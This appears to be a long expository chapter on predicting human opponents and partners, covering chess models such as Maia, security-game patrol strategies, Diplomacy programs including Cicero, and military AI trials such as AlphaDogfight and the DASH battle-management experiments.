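Predicting whether a player will blunder is easier than predicting which blunder they will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the network was right 71.7 per cent of the time, or 67.7 per cent when given only the board. For common positions, they also predicted whether more than a tenth of the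 people who faced a position would blunder there. Their best network was right 76.9 per cent of the time on this task. Accuracy was probably higher because grouping many people's decisions averages out some of the noise.

The position itself provides most of this information. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied endings with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. There a blunder is any move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, the ratio β = b/n measures the danger of the position. The researchers found that the share of players who blundered was roughly

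β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where c is how many times likelier a player is to choose a given safe move than a given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for amateurs in three-minute games and about 100 for elite tournament players. With nine blunders among ten legal moves, the formula gives a blunder rate of 37.5 per cent for the amateurs and about 8 per cent for the elite players. The elite players were more skilled, but tournament games usually allow more time as well.

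On a balanced set of amateur moves, the difficulty of the position alone predicted blunders with 75 per cent accuracy. The player's rating predicted them with 55 per cent accuracy and the time remaining with 53 per cent, and neither improved the prediction once difficulty was known. But when the researchers compared players facing the same position, rating predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has fully explained why.

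### Randomness and personal habits

Even a perfect model would often be wrong, because the same player may choose differently when the same position comes up again. As in the quantal response example, a model is right most often if it always predicts the most likely move, so its accuracy is limited by how often players choose that move. Knowing more about the player can raise this limit. Suppose half the players at some rating always recapture with the knight and the other half always with the bishop. A model given only the rating is right half the time, while one also given the player's habit is always right. If every player instead chooses between the two at random with equal probability, knowing who is playing does not help.

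McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, measured how much of the apparent randomness comes from personal habits. They made a separate model for each player by further training the Maia 1900 network on that player's games. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of these personal models with that of whichever Maia best fitted the player's rating.

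| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the general one, probably because it learned chance features of those games as if they were the player's habits. Accuracy was still rising at 40,000 games, so the highest achievable accuracy for these amateurs is above 58 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

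Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the researchers could name the player 98 per cent of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. When they used only the blunders, they were right 99 per cent of the time, so a player's mistakes are partly characteristic of that player and not purely random. Favourite openings help a great deal. Without the first 15 moves by each side, the success rate for all moves dropped to 55 per cent. A small advantage in predicting each move also adds up over 100 games, so a model can identify a player almost perfectly and still mispredict two of every five moves.

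A newer method needs far less data on the individual player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, a program that first finds known players who resemble the new one and starts from their models. With 20 games by the new player, it improved accuracy by more than 1.9 points. But the method still needs long records of similar players. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, the known players had contributed around 2,500 games each.

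### Handicap chess

In handicap chess, or odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. An engine that expects perfect replies is poorly suited to this, because against perfect replies a side without its queen should lose whatever it does. Let V(a, r) be the result if the engine plays a and the opponent replies r. An ordinary engine in effect scores a move by its worst case,

min_r V(a, r),

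while an engine with a model of human replies can use the average,

Σ_r P(r | a) V(a, r).

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a player must choose between a quiet move and a risky trap. Both lose unless the opponent makes a mistake, which happens 5 per cent of the time after the quiet move and 30 per cent of the time after the trap. Both moves are worth −1 in the worst case, but on average the quiet move is worth −0.9 and the trap −0.4. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares playing such traps to giving up the safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which is to choose each option at random with equal probability, to exploit a pattern in an opponent's play.

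Leela's developers first had it play at odds, starting without some of its pieces, using their ordinary networks and a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose moves on the assumption that its opponent is weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play worsened quickly as more pieces were removed. Without a bishop, the network seemed to play as if the bishop were still there, and failed to protect pawns that needed it. The developers then trained special networks for odds games.

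The special networks have done very well against masters, though most of the scores come from informal reports. Leela Chess Zero (2024) tested one in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with Leela starting a knight down. A follower of the project later gave the result as 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses for Leela. The knight-odds program also had 164 wins, 5 draws and no losses in its other games against Lichess players rated 2400 or more, according to an unofficial tally. At queen odds, a much larger handicap, Leela reportedly won three of four three-minute games against Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world.

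These games were mostly fast, and people make more mistakes when they have little time. The Leela programs' special training also taught them both to handle positions with missing pieces, which ordinary networks had rarely seen, and to exploit human error. The match scores do not show how much each skill contributed. Even so, a player who is a queen up can lose only by making mistakes, so a program has to find positions where mistakes are likely. Individual blunders are hard to predict, but the program does not need to predict which one a grandmaster will make.

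### How an enemy commander differs from a chess player

Chess removes several difficulties that a model of an enemy commander would face. The rules of chess determine every possible move, so a model can consider all of a player's options. A commander can do something that the modeller never listed, and a model cannot give a sensible probability to an option it does not contain.

Rated chess players nearly all want to win, so "weak" in these experiments almost always means less skilled. Programs would learn little from their games about a commander who retreats because his government wants a ceasefire. Commanders also have no ratings that could be used to choose a suitable model. When Tang and colleagues applied the Maia 1100 network to players rated over 2000, its accuracy was 8 points below Maia-2's, even though these players were playing the same game on the same website as those it was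 trained on.

The training and test games also came from the same population, usually within months or a few years of each other. An army that has new weapons, or has not fought for decades, may behave quite differently from its past. Few commanders fight even the 20 comparable battles that Maia4All would need, let alone 5,000, and there is no large stock of records from similar commanders to start from.

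Some differences between war and chess could make soldiers easier to predict than chess players. Officers train in a common doctrine, follow orders, and depend on roads, fuel and bridges that limit what they can do, so a well-drilled army might be more predictable than a chess beginner. Testing this would require records of many decisions by that army in situations like the one it is about to face.

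## Whether a model of human behaviour improves a machine's results

A program that predicts people's moves well will not necessarily win more often against them. Researchers can test whether a human model helps by having people play against programs with and without one and comparing the scores. They have done this mostly in games about guarding targets and in the board game Diplomacy.

### Guarding two targets with one patrol

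In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker chooses one target to attack. The defender chooses the probability of guarding each target and draws each day's assignment at random. The attacker can watch for weeks and learn these probabilities, but he doesn't know where the guards will be on the day he attacks.

Write x_t for the probability that guards are at target t. The attacker gets a reward R_t if they are elsewhere and a penalty P_t if they catch him, so attacking t is worth on average

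U_t = x_t P_t + (1 − x_t) R_t.

The defender's average has the same form, with her own gains and losses.

Suppose one patrol protects an armoury and a storehouse. The attacker gains 5 points if he hits the unguarded target and loses 5 if the patrol catches him. The defender gains 1 whenever she catches him, but loses 9 if he hits the armoury unopposed and only 1 if he hits the storehouse. If he always picks the better target, she should guard the armoury just over half the time. He then slightly prefers the storehouse, where she breaks even on average. But the two targets are worth almost the same to him, and an attacker who can't tell them apart will choose the armoury half the time, so she loses 2 on average.

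The defender can allow for such mistakes with a quantal response model, in which the attacker usually picks better targets but not always. Or she can prepare for the worst and assume that he will attack wherever it hurts her most. A method called MATCH lies in between. It limits what she can lose through an attacker's mistake to β times what the mistake costs him:

(her result at his best target) − (her result at t) ≤ β × (his result at his best target − his result at t).

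MATCH needs no estimate of how people behave, but someone has to choose β. The table applies each approach to the example, with β = 1 and a quantal response attacker with λ = 0.5. λ sets how reliably the attacker picks the better target.

| Defender's approach | Time spent guarding the armoury | Her result if he picks his best target | Her result if λ = 0.5 | Her result if he always attacks the armoury |
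|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect attacker | just over 50% | 0 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| MATCH | 62.5% | −0.25 | −0.81 | −2.75 |
| Quantal response | 74% | −0.48 | −0.57 | −1.60 |
| Prepare for the worst | 83% | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The quantal response strategy does best if the estimate of λ is right. Against an attacker who rarely makes mistakes, it loses more than MATCH does because it guards against mistakes he won't make.

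### Experiments with human attackers

Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California tested these approaches with an online game called The Guards and the Treasure. It has three guards and eight gates, which are modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Participants saw the rewards and penalties at each gate and the probability that a guard was there, then chose one gate to open.

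In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) compared ten defender strategies under seven payoff structures (sets of rewards and penalties). At least 80 people played each combination, and they were paid 50 cents plus one cent for every point they won. Strategies based on quantal response clearly beat the one designed for a perfect attacker under six of the seven payoff structures, and the one designed for the worst case under all seven. As expected, the worst-case strategy gave the steadiest results from one attacker to the next, but its average result was poor.

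Modelling human behaviour did not always help. Yang and colleagues also built strategies on prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities and dislike losses, and these generally did worse than the quantal response strategies. In two further payoff structures, the quantal response strategy left one gate almost unguarded although a break-in there carried a heavy penalty, and more than a tenth of the participants attacked it. A version that assumed people would favour the least guarded gate protected that gate better and did significantly better overall.

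MATCH then beat quantal response in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012), which tested them in 8,823 games with 363 people. Each player received $1.50 plus 15 cents a point in a sample of their games. Across 100 new payoff structures, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, with no clear difference in 52. The researchers chose these structures to range from ones where the two methods guard the gates almost identically to ones where they differ greatly, so the proportions would not hold for payoffs drawn at random.

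The quantal response model was probably at fault, since people's choices differed significantly from its predictions in 83 of the 100 structures. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 structures where MATCH had won, and the best values ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. When they ran the games again with the new values, MATCH still won significantly in eight structures and lost in none. Tuning λ therefore did not put quantal response ahead in these structures, but because all 15 were chosen from those MATCH had already won, the result is little guide to how the two would compare elsewhere.

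### A better model overtakes the robust method

The next year Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people choose with some randomness, but changed what they were assumed to be weighing up. Quantal response supposes that an attacker works out the average value of each target correctly and then chooses with some error. In the new model, called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), he merely adds up the numbers on the screen, giving each a weight:

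Û_t = w₁x_t + w₂R_t + w₃P_t.

The probability of attacking target t is then proportional to exp(Û_t). Using data from 33 people who each played ten games, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85 for the chance of meeting a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of meeting a guard by 10 percentage points therefore deterred people about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points on a scale that went up to 10.

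This formula described people's choices much better than ordinary quantal response did, even though its arithmetic doesn't make a guard matter more where more is at stake, as it should. Its predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 per cent of 100 payoff structures, against 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the formula lowered the figure to 44 per cent.

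Nguyen and colleagues then compared defender strategies in 11,102 games with 547 people. The table gives the number of payoff structures in which each strategy did significantly better, along with the earlier result for quantal response.

| Attackers and game | Model used by the defender | Opposing method | Model better | No clear difference | Opposing method better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | Quantal response | MATCH | 6 | 52 | 42 |
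| Online workers, 8 targets | SUQR | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | SUQR | MATCH with SUQR added | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | SUQR | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | SUQR, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | SUQR, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were serving or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, but not perfectly. The SUQR strategy outscored the strategy for a perfect attacker in all 22 payoff structures, and significantly so in 19. However, SUQR was using weights learned from online workers, and its lead over MATCH shrank. Its lead also shrank in the larger game, which had 24 targets and nine guards, until the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices made in that game.

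A model of human behaviour therefore improved the defender's results when it was good and fitted to the particular people and game, and the advantage narrowed when the people or the game changed. A defender with only a crude model did better with a method that limits the losses from a wrong prediction. The two approaches can also be combined. MATCH improved markedly when Nguyen and colleagues used the SUQR formula to measure the attacker's mistakes and the SUQR model to choose β. SUQR alone did only slightly better than this version.

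These results all come from one research group testing its own methods. The attackers could see the payoffs and the exact probabilities of meeting a guard, and they faced no risk of prison.

### From the laboratory to poachers

The airport police in Los Angeles have used a program of this kind that assumes a perfect attacker, and the US Coast Guard has used one based on quantal response to plan patrols in the port of Boston. This shows that the schedules are practical, but attacks on airports and ports are too rare to show which assumption about attackers is better.

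Poaching is common enough to supply data. In April 2014 rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tried out PAWS, a patrol-planning program that allows for a range of imperfectly rational attackers. Unlike players of the online game, poachers are not shown the chance of meeting a ranger or the value of each square kilometre, and the researchers have to guess that value from things like animal numbers and distance from a road. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier models of human attackers needed far more training data than a real security force can expect to have.

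The data are also biased, because rangers record only the snares they find. Suppose poachers set 100 snares in the north of a park and 100 in the south. Rangers patrol the north every week and find 60, but they rarely visit the south and find 10. A model trained on these records would treat the north as six times as attractive to poachers, and a patrol plan based on it would send still more rangers north.

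Models in the quantal response family were no longer the best predictors when tested on real records. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues compared many models on data from the Ugandan park. The best predictor was a collection of decision trees, which classify places by a series of yes-or-no questions and contain no theory of how poachers weigh risk against reward. In a month-long field test, rangers who followed its forecasts found a poached elephant and a number of snares. A test that short can show that the forecasts were useful, but not how much they added to the rangers' own knowledge.

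This does not contradict the laboratory results. A formula with three weights can do well when people choose by three or four numbers on a screen, but a poacher also considers footpaths, water, the weather and where relatives have been arrested. Even for simpler crimes, researchers have had to extend the formula. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* compared several models and found that combinations of SUQR with prospect theory did better still, although people distorted probabilities differently from the way prospect theory describes.

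### Why self-play failed in Diplomacy

Preparing for the worst works less well in a game of alliances such as Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to dislodge a defender, and that support may come from another player's unit. Players normally negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can signal their intentions only through their moves. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent.

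In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA purely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. After a correction for luck, its score was 78 per cent.

The same method did badly with seven players. The researchers put one DORA in a game with six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. DORA averaged 11.0 per cent, less than an equal share. When they reversed the numbers, a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORA had learned to play very well with copies of itself, but in a style that no other player used. Even repeating the training from a different random start produced a different style, and a single program from one run scored only 3 to 8 per cent among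 six from the other.

Coordination explains much of this. Suppose France and Italy want to take Munich from Germany. France can attack from Burgundy with Italian support from Tyrolia, or Italy can attack from Tyrolia with French support from Burgundy. Either plan works if both players follow it. If both give support, neither attacks and Germany keeps Munich. Experienced players tend to know which plan the other will expect, but a program that has played only against itself may have settled on the opposite one. More training of this kind would not correct the problem, because the program's choice works when the other player is a copy of itself.

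### How piKL penalises departures from human play

Copying people avoids the problem of conventions, but programs that only imitate tend to be weaker than the people they learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, looked for a compromise. They first trained a network on human games to give τ_i, the probability that a person in player i's place would choose each action. Their method, piKL, then searches for a strategy π_i that maximises

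u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ_i · KL(π_i, τ_i).

The first term is the player's ordinary payoff, given the strategies π_−i of everyone else. KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, used it to stay close to the play it had learned in training, while piKL uses it to stay close to a model of human play. The number λ_i sets how heavily departures from the human model are penalised, so a large λ_i keeps play close to that model. In quantal response, by contrast, a large λ means nearly perfect play.

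If Q(a) is the average payoff from action a, the method settles on probabilities

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the program chooses B 22 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 40 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. If the human model gave every action the same probability, the formula would reduce to quantal response, so piKL in effect adds information about people's habits to quantal response's model of their errors.

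Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the pure imitator and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that imitator. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better. DORA's choices matched only 29 per cent of human orders.

The researchers got a similar result in chess with Maia, a program trained on human games. An earlier attempt to add search to Maia had made its predictions worse. A search that stayed closer to Maia's own probabilities raised accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for those rated 1100. Search also helped the chess program Allie mainly in predicting stronger players.

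### How Diplodocus scored against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built the penalty into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their program, Diplodocus, plays against copies of itself that are all penalised for departing from human habits. The size of the penalty varies at random, so the program meets some players who stick closely to convention and others who mostly calculate. In real games it applies a low penalty to its own moves, so it plays strongly while predicting that the others will play like people.

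The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and the players knew a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by results, so that nobody would gain by secretly teaming up. The table gives average scores from this tournament and from separate games among a mixed group of programs.

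| Program | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human habits throughout training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some players paying a much lower price | 29% | 26% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starts from human play and keeps human-like move suggestions during self-play | 20% | not entered |
| BRBot | Best response to a program that imitates people | 18% | 23% |
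| DNVI | Starts from human play, then unrestricted self-play | 15% | not entered |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The clearest comparison is between DORA, which has no human model, and Diplodocus-High, which has one. The 14-point gap between their scores in games with people is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Diplodocus-High scored 27 per cent, while the six people at the table averaged about 12 per cent each. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. They also picked a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

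DNVI's result shows that the influence of human data can fade with further training. The program was first trained to imitate people, but unrestricted self-play moved it away from human conventions, and in games among programs it finished only slightly above DORA.

BRBot relies entirely on its model of human play. It learned the strategy that scores highest against that model, much as the tailored poker strategies did against their targets. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this is too much reliance, because the model makes gross errors more often than people do and BRBot learns to depend on them. Against other programs, BRBot finished 10 points behind Diplodocus-High. Against people, the gap was 4 points, less than its standard error, and the researchers say the tournament does not clearly separate the two. It also does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, some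 of whom scored nearly as well over far fewer games.

### Cicero and the game with conversation

Later in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero plays the full game, including negotiations, by combining a language model with a planning method from the piKL family. It infers from its conversations what the other players believe and intend, works out a plan, and writes messages to further it. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

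Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested whether Cicero won by talking people into helping it. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), they ran about two dozen further games between people and Cicero and analysed the messages. Cicero usually outplayed its opponents, but it was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and it won mainly through tactics. Its league record is therefore good evidence that a machine with a model of human play can do well in a game of alliances, but weak evidence that it can win people over. The record is also little evidence of how much the human model contributed, since no version of Cicero without one played in the league.

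Recent language models have made it much easier to build a Diplomacy player. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy that outscored Cicero after training on a small fraction of the data Cicero used. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including the messages, without special training. These programs have mainly played other programs, and DORA's record shows that such games can reveal little about how a program plays with people.

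### Cooking with a partner

The need for a human model is clearest when the players have exactly the same goal. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified form of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. Programs trained by self-play did extremely well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. For example, they played as if a partner would take the most efficient path, and got stuck when a person stood in the way. Programs trained with a model of human players, learned from recorded games, generally scored higher with people.

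A machine can also learn to play well with people without a human model. Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a cook with a large group of self-play partners at different levels of skill, including half-trained ones, and it worked well with people although it had never seen human data. Ordinary self-play cooks may have lacked practice with varied and clumsy partners, which human data also supply. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) noted that such methods had succeeded only in simplified settings. Diplomacy has far more conventions to learn than the cooking game, and a varied group of self-play programs may never discover the ones that people use.

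### When people adapt to the model

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to study the machine. Yang and colleagues did not tell participants the results of their attacks until the end of the session. In the Diplomacy tournament, all the players were anonymous. But an enemy who faces the same patrols or program for months can learn how the model predicts he will act.

A plan based on a model of the attacker can hold up if he gets better at pursuing the same aim but fail if his aim changes. In the example of the armoury and the storehouse, a defender who relies on quantal response has planned for a careless attacker. If he becomes perfectly careful, her loss falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.48, though she could now do better with another strategy. If he instead decides that he wants the armoury whatever the consequences, her loss rises to 1.60, while a defender who had prepared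 for the worst would lose only 0.67.

People also respond to their own successes and failures. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar and colleagues had the same participants play a security game over several rounds, with the defender re-estimating her model after each. Existing models accounted for where people had attacked but not whether the attacks had worked. People tended to return to targets similar to those where they had succeeded and avoid targets similar to those where they had failed, and a model that included this tendency did better. The early rounds were a particular problem because a defender who has tried only one way of placing her guards has not seen how people respond to any other, and collecting more data from the same placement does not help.

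Old poaching records become less useful each time the patrols improve. If rangers clear the north of the park, poachers may move south, where the model has hardly any data. Rangers can reduce the problem by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, but they will find fewer snares that week.

An opponent who sets out to exploit a program can do more damage than one whose play drifts. The two-player version of DORA beat top human players who had practised against it, but when Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, that program won about 90 per cent of games. Extra search by DORA during play reduced this only to 86 per cent. DORA had no model of human behaviour, so a program can be exploitable even without one. A human model adds another weakness, because an opponent can deliberately mislead it.

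Researchers have mostly responded by limiting how far a program relies on its model, as in the restricted poker strategies. MATCH uses β to limit the losses from mistakes, and Diplodocus allows for players who follow human habits to different degrees. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) addresses the same problem in security games where the defender has misjudged the attacker, and treats the defender's deception as a form of insurance. With each method, someone still has to decide how much to trust the model, and past data can't determine that if the opponent is about to change.

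Adaptation can help the machine when the players are partners. A person who plays a cooking game with the same program for an hour may learn to keep out of its way, and two allies who meet repeatedly can settle on a convention that neither began with. But an enemy who has worked out what the machine predicts has a strong reason to do something else.

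## Military trials that compared machines with pilots and staff officers

Most of the attackers in the security-game experiments were online workers playing for a few dollars. Military trials use trained pilots and staff officers, which makes the human side more realistic. But the trials are short, and organisers often publish one or two favourable figures without the full record. The machine also rarely faces an opponent who is free to use unexpected tactics.

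### A simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated fights between a program and an experienced F-16 pilot. The program, written by a small company called Heron Systems, had beaten those of seven other teams. It won all five fights against the pilot, who was known by his call sign, Banger, and wore a virtual-reality headset. Both sides flew the same simulated F-16 at close range, armed only with a gun.

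The simulator gave the program the exact position and motion of both aircraft, while the pilot had to search for his opponent through the headset. In a real fight, a program would depend on radar, cameras and other sensors, which can lose a target or be jammed. The 5–0 score therefore reflects both skill at manoeuvring and an advantage in information, and the trial never tested the program without that advantage.

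The program also relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. US Air Force rules forbid these in training because the aircraft may collide, so the pilot had little practice against them. In the simulator, a collision put nobody in danger. The pilot changed his tactics in the later fights and survived longer, but he had little time to find a weakness in five short fights. By contrast, Kellin Pelrine had a whole set of game records to study before he beat the best Go programs.

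### Flights in real fighters

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew close-range mock combat against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during the fights. Over 21 flights, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software's code.

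DARPA did not disclose who had won when it announced the fights in April 2024, so it is not publicly known whether the program fought better than the pilot in the other aircraft. The flights are still good evidence that a program can control a real fighter in close combat while obeying the safety rules that people follow in training.

Pilots in modern air combat often fire missiles at aircraft they never see. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab, which makes the Swedish Gripen fighter, and the German company Helsing tested Centaur, Helsing's program for this kind of combat. Centaur flew a Gripen E on three flights with a safety pilot on board, manoeuvring the aircraft and telling the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D, and the testers varied the starting distances and speeds. The companies described what Centaur could do but did not report its wins and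 losses, so the results can't be used to rank it against a human pilot.

A machine that flies well may be of little use if crews don't trust it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

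### Choosing weapons in DASH-2

Planning trials have produced more figures than flight trials. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers have about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job, working alongside the officers and enlisted personnel who do that job, which is to direct aircraft from the ground or from a command aircraft. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

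In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon and aircraft to destroy a given target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this unaided and then wrote software to help them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the software on the speed, number and quality of their solutions.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the machines matched people in accuracy, made recommendations in under ten seconds, and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

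Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the machines had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had taken some 16 minutes to produce three. A course of action is a military plan that assigns forces to tasks, places and times to reach a stated aim. Breaking Defense calculated that the machines were 400 times faster per plan. But Claude cautioned that not all of the machines' plans would work. For example, he told The War Zone, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor.

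Both accounts can be true, because matching people's accuracy is a low standard if their own plans often fail. According to the release, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid in one case. The developers expected a single change to the algorithm to raise this to more than 90 per cent, but they had not yet made the change.

The number of options a tool produces is a poor measure of how much it helps if someone has to check them. Two tools averaged about 300 solutions a problem. If 70 per cent of 300 options were valid, 90 would not work, and an officer would need two and a half hours to check all 300 at half a minute each. Subtle errors such as the infrared one also take more expertise to spot than absurd ones. A better test would measure how long a crew with the tool takes to settle on a sound plan, including checking time. The organisers ran crews with tools, but the Department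 of War release gives no separate accuracy figure for those crews.

### Courses of action in DASH-3

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on larger plans. Six companies and a military team again supplied the tools. The problems included planning an air strike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a disabled navy ship.

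People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It described the commander's goals and gave data on missiles and jammers, including each one's chance of defeating a given target. The participants had an hour to solve problems that combined forces in the air, at sea, in space and elsewhere.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The best tool scored 97 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that machines generated plans in under a minute and were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. These two figures do not match closely, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes. They may refer to different tasks or tools.

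Ohlund also said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning confident but false or irrelevant output. That is encouraging after the errors in DASH-2, but a plan with no invented facts can still be a bad plan.

### How much the DASH-3 figures prove

Ohlund acknowledged many of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the operators tasks outside their normal training. Most knew Air Force air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put them under time pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48 per cent is therefore the score of stressed people doing unfamiliar work, and a crew planning the kind of strike it rehearses every month might do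 much better.

The battle managers also had to work with unfamiliar data. They normally use classified networks that hold real figures for weapons and aircraft. Approving new software for those networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations. This let the companies take part, but it deprived the battle managers of information they already knew how to use.

Before the test, the developers of the best tool did a lot of work to put all the data into a consistent form, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into something the software could process. The times of 19 minutes and one minute don't include this work. If it took an engineer eight hours, the tool would have to solve 27 problems, saving about 18 minutes on each, before it saved any time overall. The preparation hardly matters if the same data can be used for months, but it matters a lot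 if new weapons and intelligence reports arrive every few hours.

The comparison also sets the best tool against typical crews. Suppose six tools each get 80 per cent of their plans right on average. If judges score 30 plans from each, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one tool will get 90 per cent or more by luck. Luck of this kind could not produce a gap of 49 points, but it may have raised the best tool's score. Henley gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans judged, so readers cannot compare a typical tool with a typical crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

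Air Force assessors decided which plans were viable, and neither account reports whether they knew which plans came from machines. The simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. DASH-3 therefore did not thoroughly test the weather-related weakness that Claude described in the DASH-2 tools.

The most important limit is that nobody carried out the plans against a live opponent, so this kind of test cannot show whether a machine can predict an enemy. The assessors judged only whether a plan could be carried out. A plan may allow correctly for fuel, range and timing and still fail because the enemy has moved a missile battery or anticipated the direction of the attack.

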